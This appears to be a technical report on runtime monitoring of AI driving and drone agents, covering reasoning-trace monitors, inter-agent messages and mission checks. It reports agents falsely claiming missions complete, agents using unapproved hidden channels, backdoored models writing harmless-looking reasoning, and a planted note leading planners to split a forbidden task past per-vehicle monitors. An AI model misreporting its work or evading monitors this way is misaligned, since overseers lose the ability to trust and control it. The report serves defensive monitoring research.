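| Judge | F1 with raw positions | F1 with lane evidence | Median time per verdict with lane evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small model run locally | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
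| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Lane evidence helped every judge, mostly by reducing false alarms on bends. In one scene the model wrote that it would move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin. Relative to the lane, the car did so, moving from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which could look like the opposite manoeuvre without the lane evidence.

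The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the lane evidence, because Yu and colleagues also adapted the judge's scoring instructions and examples to suit it. Some errors remained. For example, one judge rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving forward at a few centimetres a second. The evidence also leaves out other vehicles, so when the model writes that it will keep its distance, the judge has to guess from the car's own speed whether the gap is closing.

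### Many inconsistent trajectories are harmless

Annotators separately labelled each trajectory as safe or unsafe, depending on whether it would create a hazard if the car followed it. These are the results for the 100 pairs with reliable traces:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the text | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Consistent with the text | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

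About 27% of the inconsistent trajectories were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. If inconsistency were unrelated to safety, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in a thousand samples. The link is probably real, but nine unsafe trajectories are too few to measure its strength precisely.

A monitor that detects inconsistency perfectly would raise 26 alarms, 7 for unsafe trajectories and 19 for safe ones. It would miss the other 2 unsafe trajectories because they match their text. As a detector of unsafe trajectories, it would have a precision of 27%, a recall of 78% and an F1 of 0.40.

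The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 has already reached this level, flagging the same 7 unsafe trajectories and 18 safe ones. A better judge would hardly help, because most inconsistencies are harmless and some dangerous trajectories match their text. Precision would also be lower on ordinary roads if unsafe trajectories were rarer there.

These figures leave out the pairs with unreliable traces. The full set of 150 contained 17 unsafe trajectories, 8 of which had unreliable traces. A monitor that used only reliable traces could therefore catch at most 7 of the 17 by detecting inconsistency. Catching the others requires a check that doesn't depend on the text.

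To find more dangerous examples, Yu and colleagues ran the model through 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and selected 15 pairs in which the trace was reliable and the trajectory unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs were inconsistent. The lane-aware monitor typically flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge, and the waypoint monitor flagged 7 to 9, so lane evidence no longer had a clear advantage. Human agreement was also lower, with a second annotator accepting only 13 of the 19 reliability labels on the initial selection.

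On the original 100 pairs, two simple monitors that ignore the text did worse. One looks for unusual camera images and caught at most 3 of the 9 unsafe trajectories. The other raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught 4 and raised 33 false alarms. This comparison does not show that reading the trace works better than a good check of the trajectory against surrounding traffic, because the simulator did not provide some data that stronger safety monitors need.

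### Acting on an alarm

Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needed 3.75 seconds for a typical lane-aware verdict, so one copy could check about one trajectory in 38. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels over 110 metres in those 3.75 seconds. Jev 1.14 nearly kept up, but it had the lowest F1 of the four lane-aware versions and raised 22 false alarms on the 74 consistent trajectories. A monitor may not need to check every trajectory, since each one overlaps heavily with the next, but Yu and colleagues did not establish how many it can safely skip.

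The right alarm threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If the lane-aware monitor acts only on a score of 1, between 77% and 88% of its alarms are correct, but it catches only 27% to 42% of the inconsistent trajectories. That threshold might suit an alarm that switches the vehicle to a fallback controller, since a false alarm could make it brake in traffic for no reason. If the monitor acts on any score below 5, it catches at least 92% of the inconsistent trajectories, but more than half of its alarms are false. That threshold is useful only when a false alarm does little harm, such as when the alarm just marks a moment in the log for later review.

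Waiting for a second alarm also reduces false alarms. On the 92 pairs with enough history, the lane-aware monitor with Qwen3.5-4B caught 22 of 25 inconsistent trajectories and raised 16 false alarms. When it had to flag two trajectories in a row, it raised only 2 false alarms but caught only 15 inconsistent trajectories. The seven additional misses are a bigger drawback than the delay, because the second trajectory arrives a tenth of a second after the first.

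All these tests used recorded pairs, and no alarm changed how the car drove. They measure detection but don't show whether braking or switching controllers in response to an alarm would prevent collisions.

### Does the reasoning cause the action?

Observation alone cannot establish whether a reasoning trace influences the trajectory. A model that sees a pedestrian may write about her and also brake, without the writing affecting the braking. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) that has this problem. When they disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the same family, trajectories shifted 5.3 times as much when the reasoning also changed, but the disturbance could have caused both changes separately.

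A stronger test replaces the reasoning text, keeps the images the same and measures whether the trajectory changes. Three studies from 2026 intervened on the reasoning, and they appear to disagree about Alpamayo 1.5.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated reasoning had almost no influence on its trajectory. In a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, they replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives, including one that called for emergency braking at a red light and others that called for a left or right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory did not respond to any of them, even when the researchers also hid the camera images and the car's recent motion. Another driving model, OpenREAD, responded only when they hid the images.

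This experiment covered four models and one scene, and Chembu and colleagues call it an existence proof. Their larger results concern different questions. Across 13 models, the ability to answer questions about cause and effect in a scene had almost no correlation with trajectory accuracy (r = −0.1), but this result compares models with each other and doesn't show whether any one model uses its own reasoning.

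Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached a different conclusion. They intervened on the reasoning of three models and also measured how well each model's text matched its actions. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly influenced its actions, although the amount depended on how visually prominent the relevant part of the scene was. ORION's reasoning was epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanied the actions without influencing them. Yet ORION's text matched its actions best of the three, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a model's reasoning influences its actions.

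### Measuring the effect in metres

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, put numbers on the effect. They edited the reasoning of four models and recorded how far the trajectory moved. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased the original text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

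**Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)**

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. If Δ is near zero, changing the meaning of the reasoning had about as much effect as rewording it. To put the results on a common scale, they divided Δ by how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

The test of Alpamayo 1.5 used 349 real driving events. One edit reversed or otherwise changed the decision in the model's stated reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". It moved the trajectory an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, and the final point 2.09 metres more. Blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 metres on average, so the edit had 19% as much effect. The other two edits that changed the decision had 14% and 18% as much effect as blanking the cameras.

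Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved the trajectory only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did. This suggests that the text is usually redundant, because the model can get the same decision from the images, but that contradictory text can still change the trajectory. For ORION, changing the decision stated in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, while deleting the text moved the trajectory 0.18 metres more than paraphrasing did, so the presence of text affected ORION more than its meaning.

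| Study | Intervention | Where | Alpamayo 1.5 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chembu and colleagues | Five contradictory texts, with and without images | One recorded scene | No effect | Not in this experiment |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Intervention on the reasoning, alongside measures of agreement | Driving simulator | Strong effect | No effect |
| Manalu and colleagues | Changed decisions, compared with paraphrases | 349 recorded events for Alpamayo, 799 scenes for ORION | 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras | Little effect from meaning |

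### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a strong effect. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because they compare it with the effect of blinding the car, which is a very demanding standard. But a 2-metre shift at the end of a trajectory is more than half the width of a typical lane. The effect also looks strong next to ORION's, so the measurements by Manalu and colleagues fit the contrast that Nguyen and colleagues found.

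The choice of scene probably accounts for more of it. An average over hundreds of events can include many in which the text has no effect. If visual prominence limits the text's influence, the text should have little influence in a scene with a clear green light at an open junction. This does not explain the result with the images hidden, when the text should have had more influence. The same result would occur if a fault kept the replacement text from reaching the part of the model that generates trajectories, so the test needs repeating on more scenes, with an edit already known to change the trajectory.

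The models also differ in design. ORION's planner receives an internal signal from the language model rather than the written text, so editing the text cannot directly change the trajectory. In Alpamayo 1.5, a separate trajectory generator draws on the language model that wrote the reasoning.

The evidence suggests that the stated reasoning partly influences the trajectory in Alpamayo 1.5 and has little or no influence in ORION. A developer would have to repeat the test for each new model. Even in Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the reasoning does not reliably correct a bad trajectory.

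Manalu and colleagues also report that in 155 events where Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, the trajectory ended on the stated side only 71 times, slightly worse than chance. But they judged the side from the trajectory's sideways endpoint. If they measured it from the car's initial heading, the manoeuvre around the rubbish bin would count as a contradiction, because the road curved right. The median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 0.01 metres apart, as one might expect if most of these manoeuvres were small and the bends in the road were large. The 26% inconsistency rate in *Drive the Thoughts* is a better guide, although it covers only reliable traces.

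In their other test, they removed an object from the images, such as the stopped truck that the model had given as its reason for moving over. In its new reasoning, the model never treated the missing object as present. This is good evidence that the text depends on the images. However, the new trajectory did not always match the new decision, so text that responds to the scene can still be wrong about what the car will do.

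### Better driving without better reasoning

Developers often train a driving model further by rewarding trajectories close to those of human drivers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this training also improves the model's reasoning. It distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action.

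For 200 samples, an annotator compared the reasoning traces from versions of Alpamayo before and after this stage of training, judging whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version often produced a more accurate trajectory even when its reasoning was no better or worse. An operator therefore can't assume that the monitor will work as before after an update that improves driving scores.

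Trajectory accuracy and the consistency of stated reasoning can still improve together. When Foutter and colleagues trained their planner only on trajectory accuracy, its average error fell from 6.12 to 4.17 metres, and the share of traces that passed all the consistency checks rose from 27.7% to 43.4%. They then added a reward from a second model, Pinocchio, which checks whether the scene description, justification, decision and trajectory agree. This raised the share to 61.4%, with an average error of 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect the particular way Gemini scores traces.

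On 66 images with added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists, the planner trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate trajectory for a matching reason in 7.6% of cases (about five images), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference could easily be chance, and both models failed in more than 90% of cases.

Rewarding agreement could also teach a model to write text that fits whatever trajectory it is about to produce, including a bad one. The mismatch, which is the monitor's only signal, would then disappear. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce fully consistent reasoning while choosing the action through a different process.

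Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between a model's reasoning and its actions also weakens its reasoning about cause and effect. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with such a reward, answered 36.9% of their questions about cause and effect correctly. A general-purpose model from the family it is built on answered 70.6% correctly, and random guessing would give 45.8%. They suggest that the reward ties the reasoning to familiar trajectories. They did not retrain any model to test this, and they counted answers as wrong when their software could not read them, so the cause remains uncertain.

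### Reading an agent's reasoning

The same questions apply to an agent that makes tool calls, and some are easier to check. If the model writes that the drone has reached 20 metres, the monitor can check the telemetry. If it writes that the drone will fly 60 metres north, the monitor can check the coordinates in the call. The stated reasoning is most useful when it includes a goal that the call does not show, such as surveying a particular field.

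However, the operator may never see the model's full reasoning, because the provider of a commercial model may return only a summary of it, or none at all. A summary can leave out the sentence that would have revealed the mistake, and it can introduce errors. A monitor should treat missing reasoning as missing information, never as a sign that the call is safe. Researchers also reported in 2026 that one frontier model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

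A complete trace can still be misleading. Yu and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of language models in general. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found that monitors were much worse at detecting a change in behaviour caused by indirect influence than one caused by an explicit instruction. Severi and colleagues showed that a model with a planted backdoor can carry out the hidden behaviour while writing harmless-looking reasoning. They suggest comparing the reasoning with the final response, which for a vehicle is the tool call. This would miss a harmful call if the model also wrote a plausible reason for it.

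Reading the reasoning also takes far longer than the gate's fixed checks. A judge that takes 3.75 seconds would more than double the length of most model turns, and a drone moving at 5 metres a second would cover about 19 metres in that time. The gate could delay calls that start a flight or send the drone somewhere new until the judge has finished, but let calls to land, return or hold position through at once, as DroneServer does when telemetry is missing. Alternatively, it could send calls immediately while the judge reads the reasoning in parallel, but then the monitor would need a way to stop a movement that has already begun.

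Models that drive cars may stop writing out their reasoning altogether so that they can respond faster. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods for reasoning in driving models. Some methods shorten the text or write it only in difficult scenes, and others replace it with internal numerical states that people cannot read. OneVL, which replaces the text, took 4.46 seconds, compared with 6.58 for a version with written reasoning, and scored slightly higher on a driving benchmark. A monitor that depends on written reasoning would not work on such a model and would have to check the trajectory directly.

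## Monitoring messages between agents

Agents that share a mission may send each other messages. A runtime monitor needs to read these messages because an agent can act on another agent's mistake without making one of its own.

### Ways to share a mission

In the simplest arrangement, one model directs every vehicle. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, built such a system for simulated ArduPilot drones. A single agent reads each drone's state and sends all the commands as tool calls, so there are no messages between agents to monitor. The six general-purpose models they tested struggled to carry out even simple swarm tasks reliably without planning tools and runtime checks.

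A planner can instead delegate parts of the mission to an agent on each vehicle, as Scout AI's Fury did. The vehicles' agents may also exchange observations directly. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) describes how one drone can report a blocked road so that its neighbours can take this into account without receiving its video. This saves bandwidth, but the receiving agents cannot see what the sender saw.

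### A false report leads to a normal-looking command

Suppose an operator wants close-up photographs of the crops in the north field, but only once nobody is standing in it. Drone A must first search the field for people from a height of 60 metres, and drone B will then take the photographs from 10 metres. Drone A flies over only the western half, but its agent writes "North field clear" to drone B's agent, which then sends its drone down over the eastern half, where a farm worker is standing.

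The command gate allows the descent because the height and position are within its limits. Drone B's reasoning trace gives the clear field as the reason for descending, which matches the action. Drone A's tool calls only move the drone and take pictures. A monitor can detect the mistake by comparing drone A's message with its flight path.

*Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) warns that a hallucination (a false statement that a model generates) can spread from agent to agent, and lists this as an open challenge.

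### What to capture

The easiest place to capture messages is a relay that all of them must pass through. For drone A's report, the record could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Drone A's agent |
| Receiver | Drone B's agent |
| Time | Observed at 10:02:05, sent at 10:02:14 |
| Content | "North field clear" |
| Message it answers | Drone B's message 17, "Can I descend?" |
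| Authority | The operator's order 3, which assigns the search to drone A |

The record needs the time of each observation as well as the time the message was sent, because a person can walk about 80 metres in a minute and a reported position can soon be out of date. It also needs the message being answered, since a reply such as "yes" can't be understood without the question. If each sender numbers its messages, a gap shows that one is missing.

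### Who sent it, and on whose authority?

The monitor should first verify the sender. An attacker on the network could alter an instruction on its way to a robot. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) identifies this threat even for a robot working alone. A digital signature guards against it. The sender computes the signature from the message with a secret key, and the signature check fails if anyone changes the message afterwards.

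However, a false message can carry a valid signature, as Drone A's report would. According to the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), the receiver must also check whether the sender has the authority to make the claim and whether independent evidence supports it.

The monitor checks authority by tracing each instruction back to a human order. If drone A tells drone B to descend, the message should cite the order that lets drone A give that instruction. An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it received, so an order to photograph a field cannot justify landing in it. If the monitor can trace an instruction only to another agent's suggestion, it should hold the instruction and ask the operator.

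Software can check part of this automatically. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou et al., 2026) describes a monitor built for a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. One of its rules raises an alarm if a vehicle enters a sensitive zone and nobody authorised the entry within a fixed time window beforehand. The rule depends on accurate clocks. With a 5-second window, the monitor reported "unknown" when the clock error was 10 seconds or more.

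### Do the reported facts match the telemetry?

In the field example, the monitor can use drone A's recorded position, height and camera angle to work out what area its camera covered. If the camera missed half the field, the report that the field is clear is unsupported. This check does not require the monitor to recognise a person in the images.

Measurements from other vehicles help when a drone's own telemetry may be wrong. *SwarmRaft* (2025) describes a system that compares the positions drones report with the distances measured between them. It does not use a language model. Across 10,000 simulated runs, the average error in the corrected positions fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarm grew. Two drones alone would benefit less, because a mismatch between their reported positions and the measured distance does not show which drone is wrong.

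A vehicle can also go back and look again, but this uses time and battery that the mission needs. Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* that robots using language models vary unpredictably in how much they re-check. A fixed rule outside the model, such as "look again before any descent below 30 metres", would be more dependable.

The monitor also needs a sensible way to handle reports it rejects. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, simulated drones collecting data from ground sensors, with a language model deciding which sensors to visit. When their system rejected a sensor's report, it used the last accepted one instead. This stopped the attacker from controlling the schedule, but the two detectors that worked this way increased data loss by 79% and 74% compared with no defence.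 A separate check, which detected no attacks but corrected schedules that neglected some sensors, reduced the loss from the attack by 37.5%.

Drone B might have an old report that the field was clear an hour ago. It would do better to treat the field's state as unknown and stay at a safe height than to use that report.

### Do the assignments conflict?

Suppose a planner tells two drones to wait 20 metres above the field's entrance. A gate that checks each command separately would allow both, and the drones could collide. Two drones might also survey the same strip if each one's plan assigns the next strip to the other. To catch these conflicts, the monitor has to keep a list of each vehicle's task, place, height and time.

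Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule limiting the number of drones in a zone. Three drones each had permission to enter, but together they exceeded the limit. The monitors on the individual drones raised no alarm, but the group monitor detected the violation.

### Is there traffic outside the approved channels?

A monitor at the relay cannot read messages sent another way, such as over a direct radio link, in a shared file or on a web page that several agents can edit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes supposedly isolated software agents that exchanged messages on an unapproved shared board. The case did not involve vehicles.

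The operator's network should therefore block every connection that the agents do not need and record attempts to make one. An independent radio receiver can also measure how much data each vehicle transmits, so that the total can be compared with the message log. In an exploratory test by Kekatos and colleagues, the vehicles reported sending 800 bytes in total, under their limit of 900, but a separate simulated receiver measured 1,200. This comparison also works on encrypted traffic, because the receiver only needs to measure volume.

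Behaviour is a weaker clue that agents are communicating outside the logged channels. If two drones change course together and no logged message explains it, they may have used another channel, or they may both have seen the same obstacle.

### Four vehicles that each obeyed the rules

In the main test by Kekatos and colleagues, a planted note led the vehicles' language-model planners to divide a forbidden task into four parts, each of which was permitted by itself. The mission contained three violations:

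- The vehicles together collected a full set of information about a protected site.
- Their combined radio transmissions exceeded a limit.
- One drone entered a sensitive zone without authorisation.

The monitors on individual vehicles detected none of the three violations. The group monitor detected all three and raised no false alarms in seven legitimate missions that resembled violations. Kekatos and colleagues repeated the mission with four copters simulated in ArduPilot software-in-the-loop and got the same verdicts.

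This is good evidence that some violations can be seen only by looking at the group as a whole, but much weaker evidence of how often such a monitor would work in practice, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the missions that broke them. Kekatos and colleagues similarly describe their tests as controlled experiments rather than a measurement of accuracy in operation.

### How far a false claim spreads

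*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how false claims spread through simulated robot teams. In one of the five tasks, six four-legged robots and three small drones patrolled a warehouse, and each had to stay in its assigned zone. An attacker who could talk to only one robot gave it a false claim, and the researchers counted how many of nine possible zone violations followed.

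They ran this task with two ways of organising the team. In one, a central planner proposed an initial plan and the robots then discussed it among themselves. In the other, the robots sent feedback only to the central planner, which revised the plan. These are the average numbers of violations:

| Model | Robots discuss the plan | Planner handles all feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 of 9 | 1.4 of 9 |
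| GPT-4o | 6.2 of 9 | 1.8 of 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 of 9 | 0.6 of 9 |

In all of these runs, the robots' instructions already included safety rules. Those rules help a robot refuse a dangerous request, but the same content can look like an ordinary status report when it comes from a teammate.

Sending everything through the planner reduced the violations even when the claim still spread. With Qwen3, an average of 7.6 of the nine robots took up the claim in some form, but few acted on it. The planner gave less consistent protection when the attacker controlled one of the robots from the start. Violations by the other eight then fell from 6 to 4.6 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 3.6 to 0.8 with Qwen3, but rose from 0 to 0.6 with GPT-4o. Relying on a central planner also means that a vehicle gets no new instructions if it loses its link to the planner.

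All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The claims were also deliberate attacks, so the figures do not measure how far an honest mistake would spread.

### Labelling unverified claims

Huang and colleagues also tested a gate for messages. It looks for evidence behind each claim, such as a robot's own inspection, and marks the claim as verified, unverified, contradictory or in need of a local check. Verified messages pass unchanged. The gate labels all other messages with a warning that the claim is not conclusive evidence, for example, that an area is clear or that somebody has approved an action.

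This was tested with Qwen3 on three tasks, each with an outside attacker and with a compromised robot. The average violation rate across these six combinations fell from 70.0% to 36.6%, but the improvement varied widely. On the warehouse patrol, where the robots discussed the plan among themselves, the rate fell from 87.5% to 37.5% with an outside attacker but only from 66.7% to 54.2% with a compromised robot.

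In three of the six combinations, robots repeated the false claim more often with the gate than without it, but violations still fell by about half. Huang and colleagues suggest the robots were repeating the claim together with its warning. A monitor that counts how many agents mention a claim could therefore overestimate the danger.

Only 92 of the gate's 610 verdicts were "verified". If most messages carry a warning, the warning does little to help an agent decide which ones to doubt, and the agent can ignore it anyway. A stricter gate could withhold unverified claims that would permit a dangerous action, such as drone B's descent, but it might also stop honest teams from working. The six comparisons all involved attacks, so they do not measure this effect.

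These multi-robot results all come from simulation. Comparable measurements from real flights seem to be rare at best. Real teams also have to cope with sensor noise, poor positioning and unreliable networks.

### Lost messages

A monitor that treats silence as good news becomes less safe as the radio link gets worse. Kekatos and colleagues repeated their three-violation mission with one report missing, and then with one vehicle's transmissions jammed. They compared a basic group monitor with one that tracked gaps in the message numbers and used its own clock to notice silent vehicles:

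| Monitor | No fault | One report lost | One vehicle jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic group monitor | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 missed | 1 detected, 2 missed |
| Monitor that tracks gaps and silence | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 "unknown" | 1 detected, 2 "unknown" |

The second monitor detected no more violations than the first, but it never reported that there were none when it lacked the evidence. In those cases, the operator could hold the vehicles in place or send one to look again.

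The monitor reacts when a vehicle stays silent for longer than a chosen limit. A limit of 2 seconds caused about 2.9 false alarms per mission, and 5 seconds caused about 0.5. A limit of 10 seconds caused none, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to notice a jammed vehicle. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 45 metres in that time.

### Ambiguous words

"North field clear" could mean that the field contains no people, no obstacles or no crop damage. It also leaves out which part of the field drone A searched. Two agents can interpret the message differently without either being obviously wrong, and a language model monitoring them might interpret it in a third way.

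A fixed format removes much of this ambiguity. Drone A's report could contain the corners of the area it searched, the time of the search and the number of people it saw. Ordinary software could then compare the area with the flight path and block the descent if part of the field was missing. Kekatos and colleagues similarly based their main results on structured reports because checks on free text depend on how well the software interprets it.

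However, the format covers only what its designers expected. If drone A sees a loose horse, its agent may have no field for it and would have to describe it in free text or leave it out.

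## Checking whether the mission was really carried out

A fixed format makes an agent's report easier to check, but the report can still be false. The most important report for the operator is usually the last one, in which the agent reports that the mission is complete. In 62 of the 123 failed DroneServer trials, the model reported success to the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke could count these false reports because they judged every flight from measurements and recorded the model's closing message separately.

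### Why the closing report is not evidence

A model writes its closing report from the text in its conversation, mainly the request, its tool calls and the replies. If that text doesn't show a failure, the report won't show it. The model may also overlook a failure that the text does show. In one DroneServer trial, the model announced "MISSION COMPLETE" although the position it gave in the same message, 1,209 metres from the launch point, contradicted this.

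Agents controlling other robots also report failed tasks as complete. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on robot tasks. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex at the end of 70.9%, and the agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents often had the evidence but did not use it. These figures do not show how often the judge would reject a true claim.

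Asking a second language model whether the first one succeeded is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models and five prompting strategies on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

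According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its models' false completion claims in its safety documentation and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

### Turning a request into measurable conditions

One DroneServer mission asks for a square with 60-metre sides at a height of 20 metres, north first, then east, south and west, followed by a landing. Software can judge this flight if somebody first turns the request into conditions like these, which use illustrative limits:

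| Condition | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Took off | The motors armed and the height then exceeded 18 m |
| Visited each corner | The drone came within 5 m of (60, 0), (60, 60), (0, 60) and (0, 0), in that order |
| Kept its height | The height stayed between 18 and 22 m from the first corner to the last |
| Landed | The drone then came to rest within 5 m of the launch point |
| Disarmed | The motors were off at the end |

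The coordinates are metres north and east of the launch point. The order matters because a drone that never takes off is already at the launch point with its motors off. In some of the PX4 trials, the drone armed and climbed but never left the launch point. A check of only the drone's final position could have passed those flights.

The agent's tools and the check should use the same definition of arrival, and it should be as strict as the mission requires. Ramos Silva and Burke originally counted a drone as having arrived if it was within 15 metres of its target, but the tool that models used to monitor a flight set the limit at 20. A model could reasonably trust the tool, stop its drone 17 metres away and fail. Changing the check's limit to 20 metres turned three failures into passes. With that limit, however, a drone could fly a square with 32-metre sides inside the intended one and still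 pass within 20 metres of every corner.

A condition can also measure the wrong thing. In their swarm tests, Iannoli and colleagues calculated coverage by adding up the ground area in each drone's camera view and dividing by the area of the target region, 400 by 300 metres. This counts overlaps more than once, so ten drones that each cover a circle of radius 62 metres would score about 100% even if they all hovered over the same spot. Their pass criterion for missions with a planning tool avoided this problem by requiring the drones to reach separate positions.

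Some missions have no single correct path. *AeroEval* (2026) uses reference trajectories for 20 navigation tasks, but in its other missions, such as cable inspection and search and track, the correct path depends on what the sensors detect. For these missions, a checker can test whether the agent's decision met a set condition. Iannoli and colleagues had drones collect readings from ground sensors and start irrigation only if the average humidity was 57% or lower or the temperature was at least 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected every reading in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. A check that the drones had visited every sensor and landed would have missed most of the wrong decisions.

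Reporting each mission condition separately is useful. *AURORA* (2026) describes a simulation in which a drone had to track a bus and a car had to receive a warning. A single "complete" label would have hidden the fact that the warning arrived before the drone was tracking the bus closely.

### Measurements the agent cannot change

The check must take its data from a source the agent cannot write to. In the DroneServer trials, a separate program with read-only access collected the telemetry. The verdicts were also based on the server's log and, where a reading needed confirmation, a recording of the MAVLink messages.

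Read-only access does not help if the agent can change what a measurement refers to. For example, an agent with permission to move the autopilot's "home" position could make "returned home" true without moving the drone. The check should store the launch coordinates itself when the motors arm. DroneServer's tools have a related fault. They record their launch reference when the server connects to the drone, so it is wrong if the drone later arms somewhere else.

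The operator should get the verdict directly, not through the agent, and see it beside the agent's claim. If the two disagree, the software can raise an alarm and hold the next mission. If telemetry is missing, the verdict should be "unknown". Over many flights, sorting the disagreements by mission and tool can reveal a fault in the software, as it did with DroneServer.

### "Accepted" does not mean "arrived"

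The most common DroneServer failure was sending the next command before the drone had arrived. All 20 cases came from a mission to fly 60 metres north and then use the autopilot's return function. The movement tool returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted the command, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived.

Suppose the drone flies at 5 metres a second and the model orders the return two seconds after the move. The drone gets at most 10 metres from the launch point before it turns back, lands and disarms. If the model then checks the telemetry, the readings show the drone on the ground at the launch point with its motors off, as the operator asked. Only the greatest distance the drone reached from the launch point shows that it never flew the 60 metres. The models reported all 20 of these failures as successes.

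The tool's description explained the difference and included an instruction to check for arrival, so better documentation alone would probably not prevent this. A tool could instead return a result only once the drone arrives, or return the distance remaining. Iannoli and colleagues gave some models tools that wait until the drones have armed, arrived or landed.

The problem is worse when the model plans only once. In the simulated system that Uysal and colleagues built, software carries out the whole plan and consults the model again only if a tool reports a failure. A step that has no effect but returns "success" therefore triggers no new plan, and the later steps start from the wrong place.

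More feedback about individual actions only slightly reduces false claims of completion. In *RUIBench*, telling the agent which actions had failed reduced the share of failed episodes in which it claimed to have completed the task from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but did not make more tasks succeed.

### When the server supplies the false report

In 30 of the 62 false reports, the model repeated a success message that DroneServer had generated. One fault, in the part of the server that runs uploaded missions, caused 16 failures. The server accepted a mission and reported it complete although the drone had not flown it. In 10 of these failures, the model passed the false message on to the operator.

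Ramos Silva and Burke corrected the server and repeated the affected trials, which removed 18 false reports and left 62. The correction did not make every mission succeed, and 32 of the remaining false reports came from the models themselves. However, in 18 failures where the error was plainly visible to the model, it never claimed success. Much of the misreporting therefore seems to depend on what the model can see, which engineers can improve without changing the model.

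Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the state of the mission must be the one that reports its status. For most missions, the server stored only the current leg of the flight. The full list of legs and the condition for finishing existed only in the model's conversation. The server could therefore accurately report "leg complete" but not "mission complete", yet its tools reported on the whole mission. They propose storing the mission in software as an explicit object, with a completion condition that engineers can test without a model. So far they have made only partial fixes.

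Their long survey flights give the principle some support. A drone completed all 19 items of a 37.8-minute flight when a script was the client and the server held the mission. When models supervised missions of the same kind, three of nine trials passed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of where the state was held, because the scripted flight used no model.

Software that holds a mission's state can still report it incorrectly. The false completion message was in the only part of the server that held this state. That part's faults were ordinary software bugs, which are easier to reproduce and fix than a model's mistakes, but finding them still requires an independent check of the flight.

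### Ten seconds without a clock

A check can also pass flights that did not do what the operator asked. Because models have no clock, only 26 of the 110 simulated hovers described earlier were within two seconds of the requested ten. All 110 passed because the check tested the height and whether the motors had armed and later disarmed, but not how long the hover lasted.

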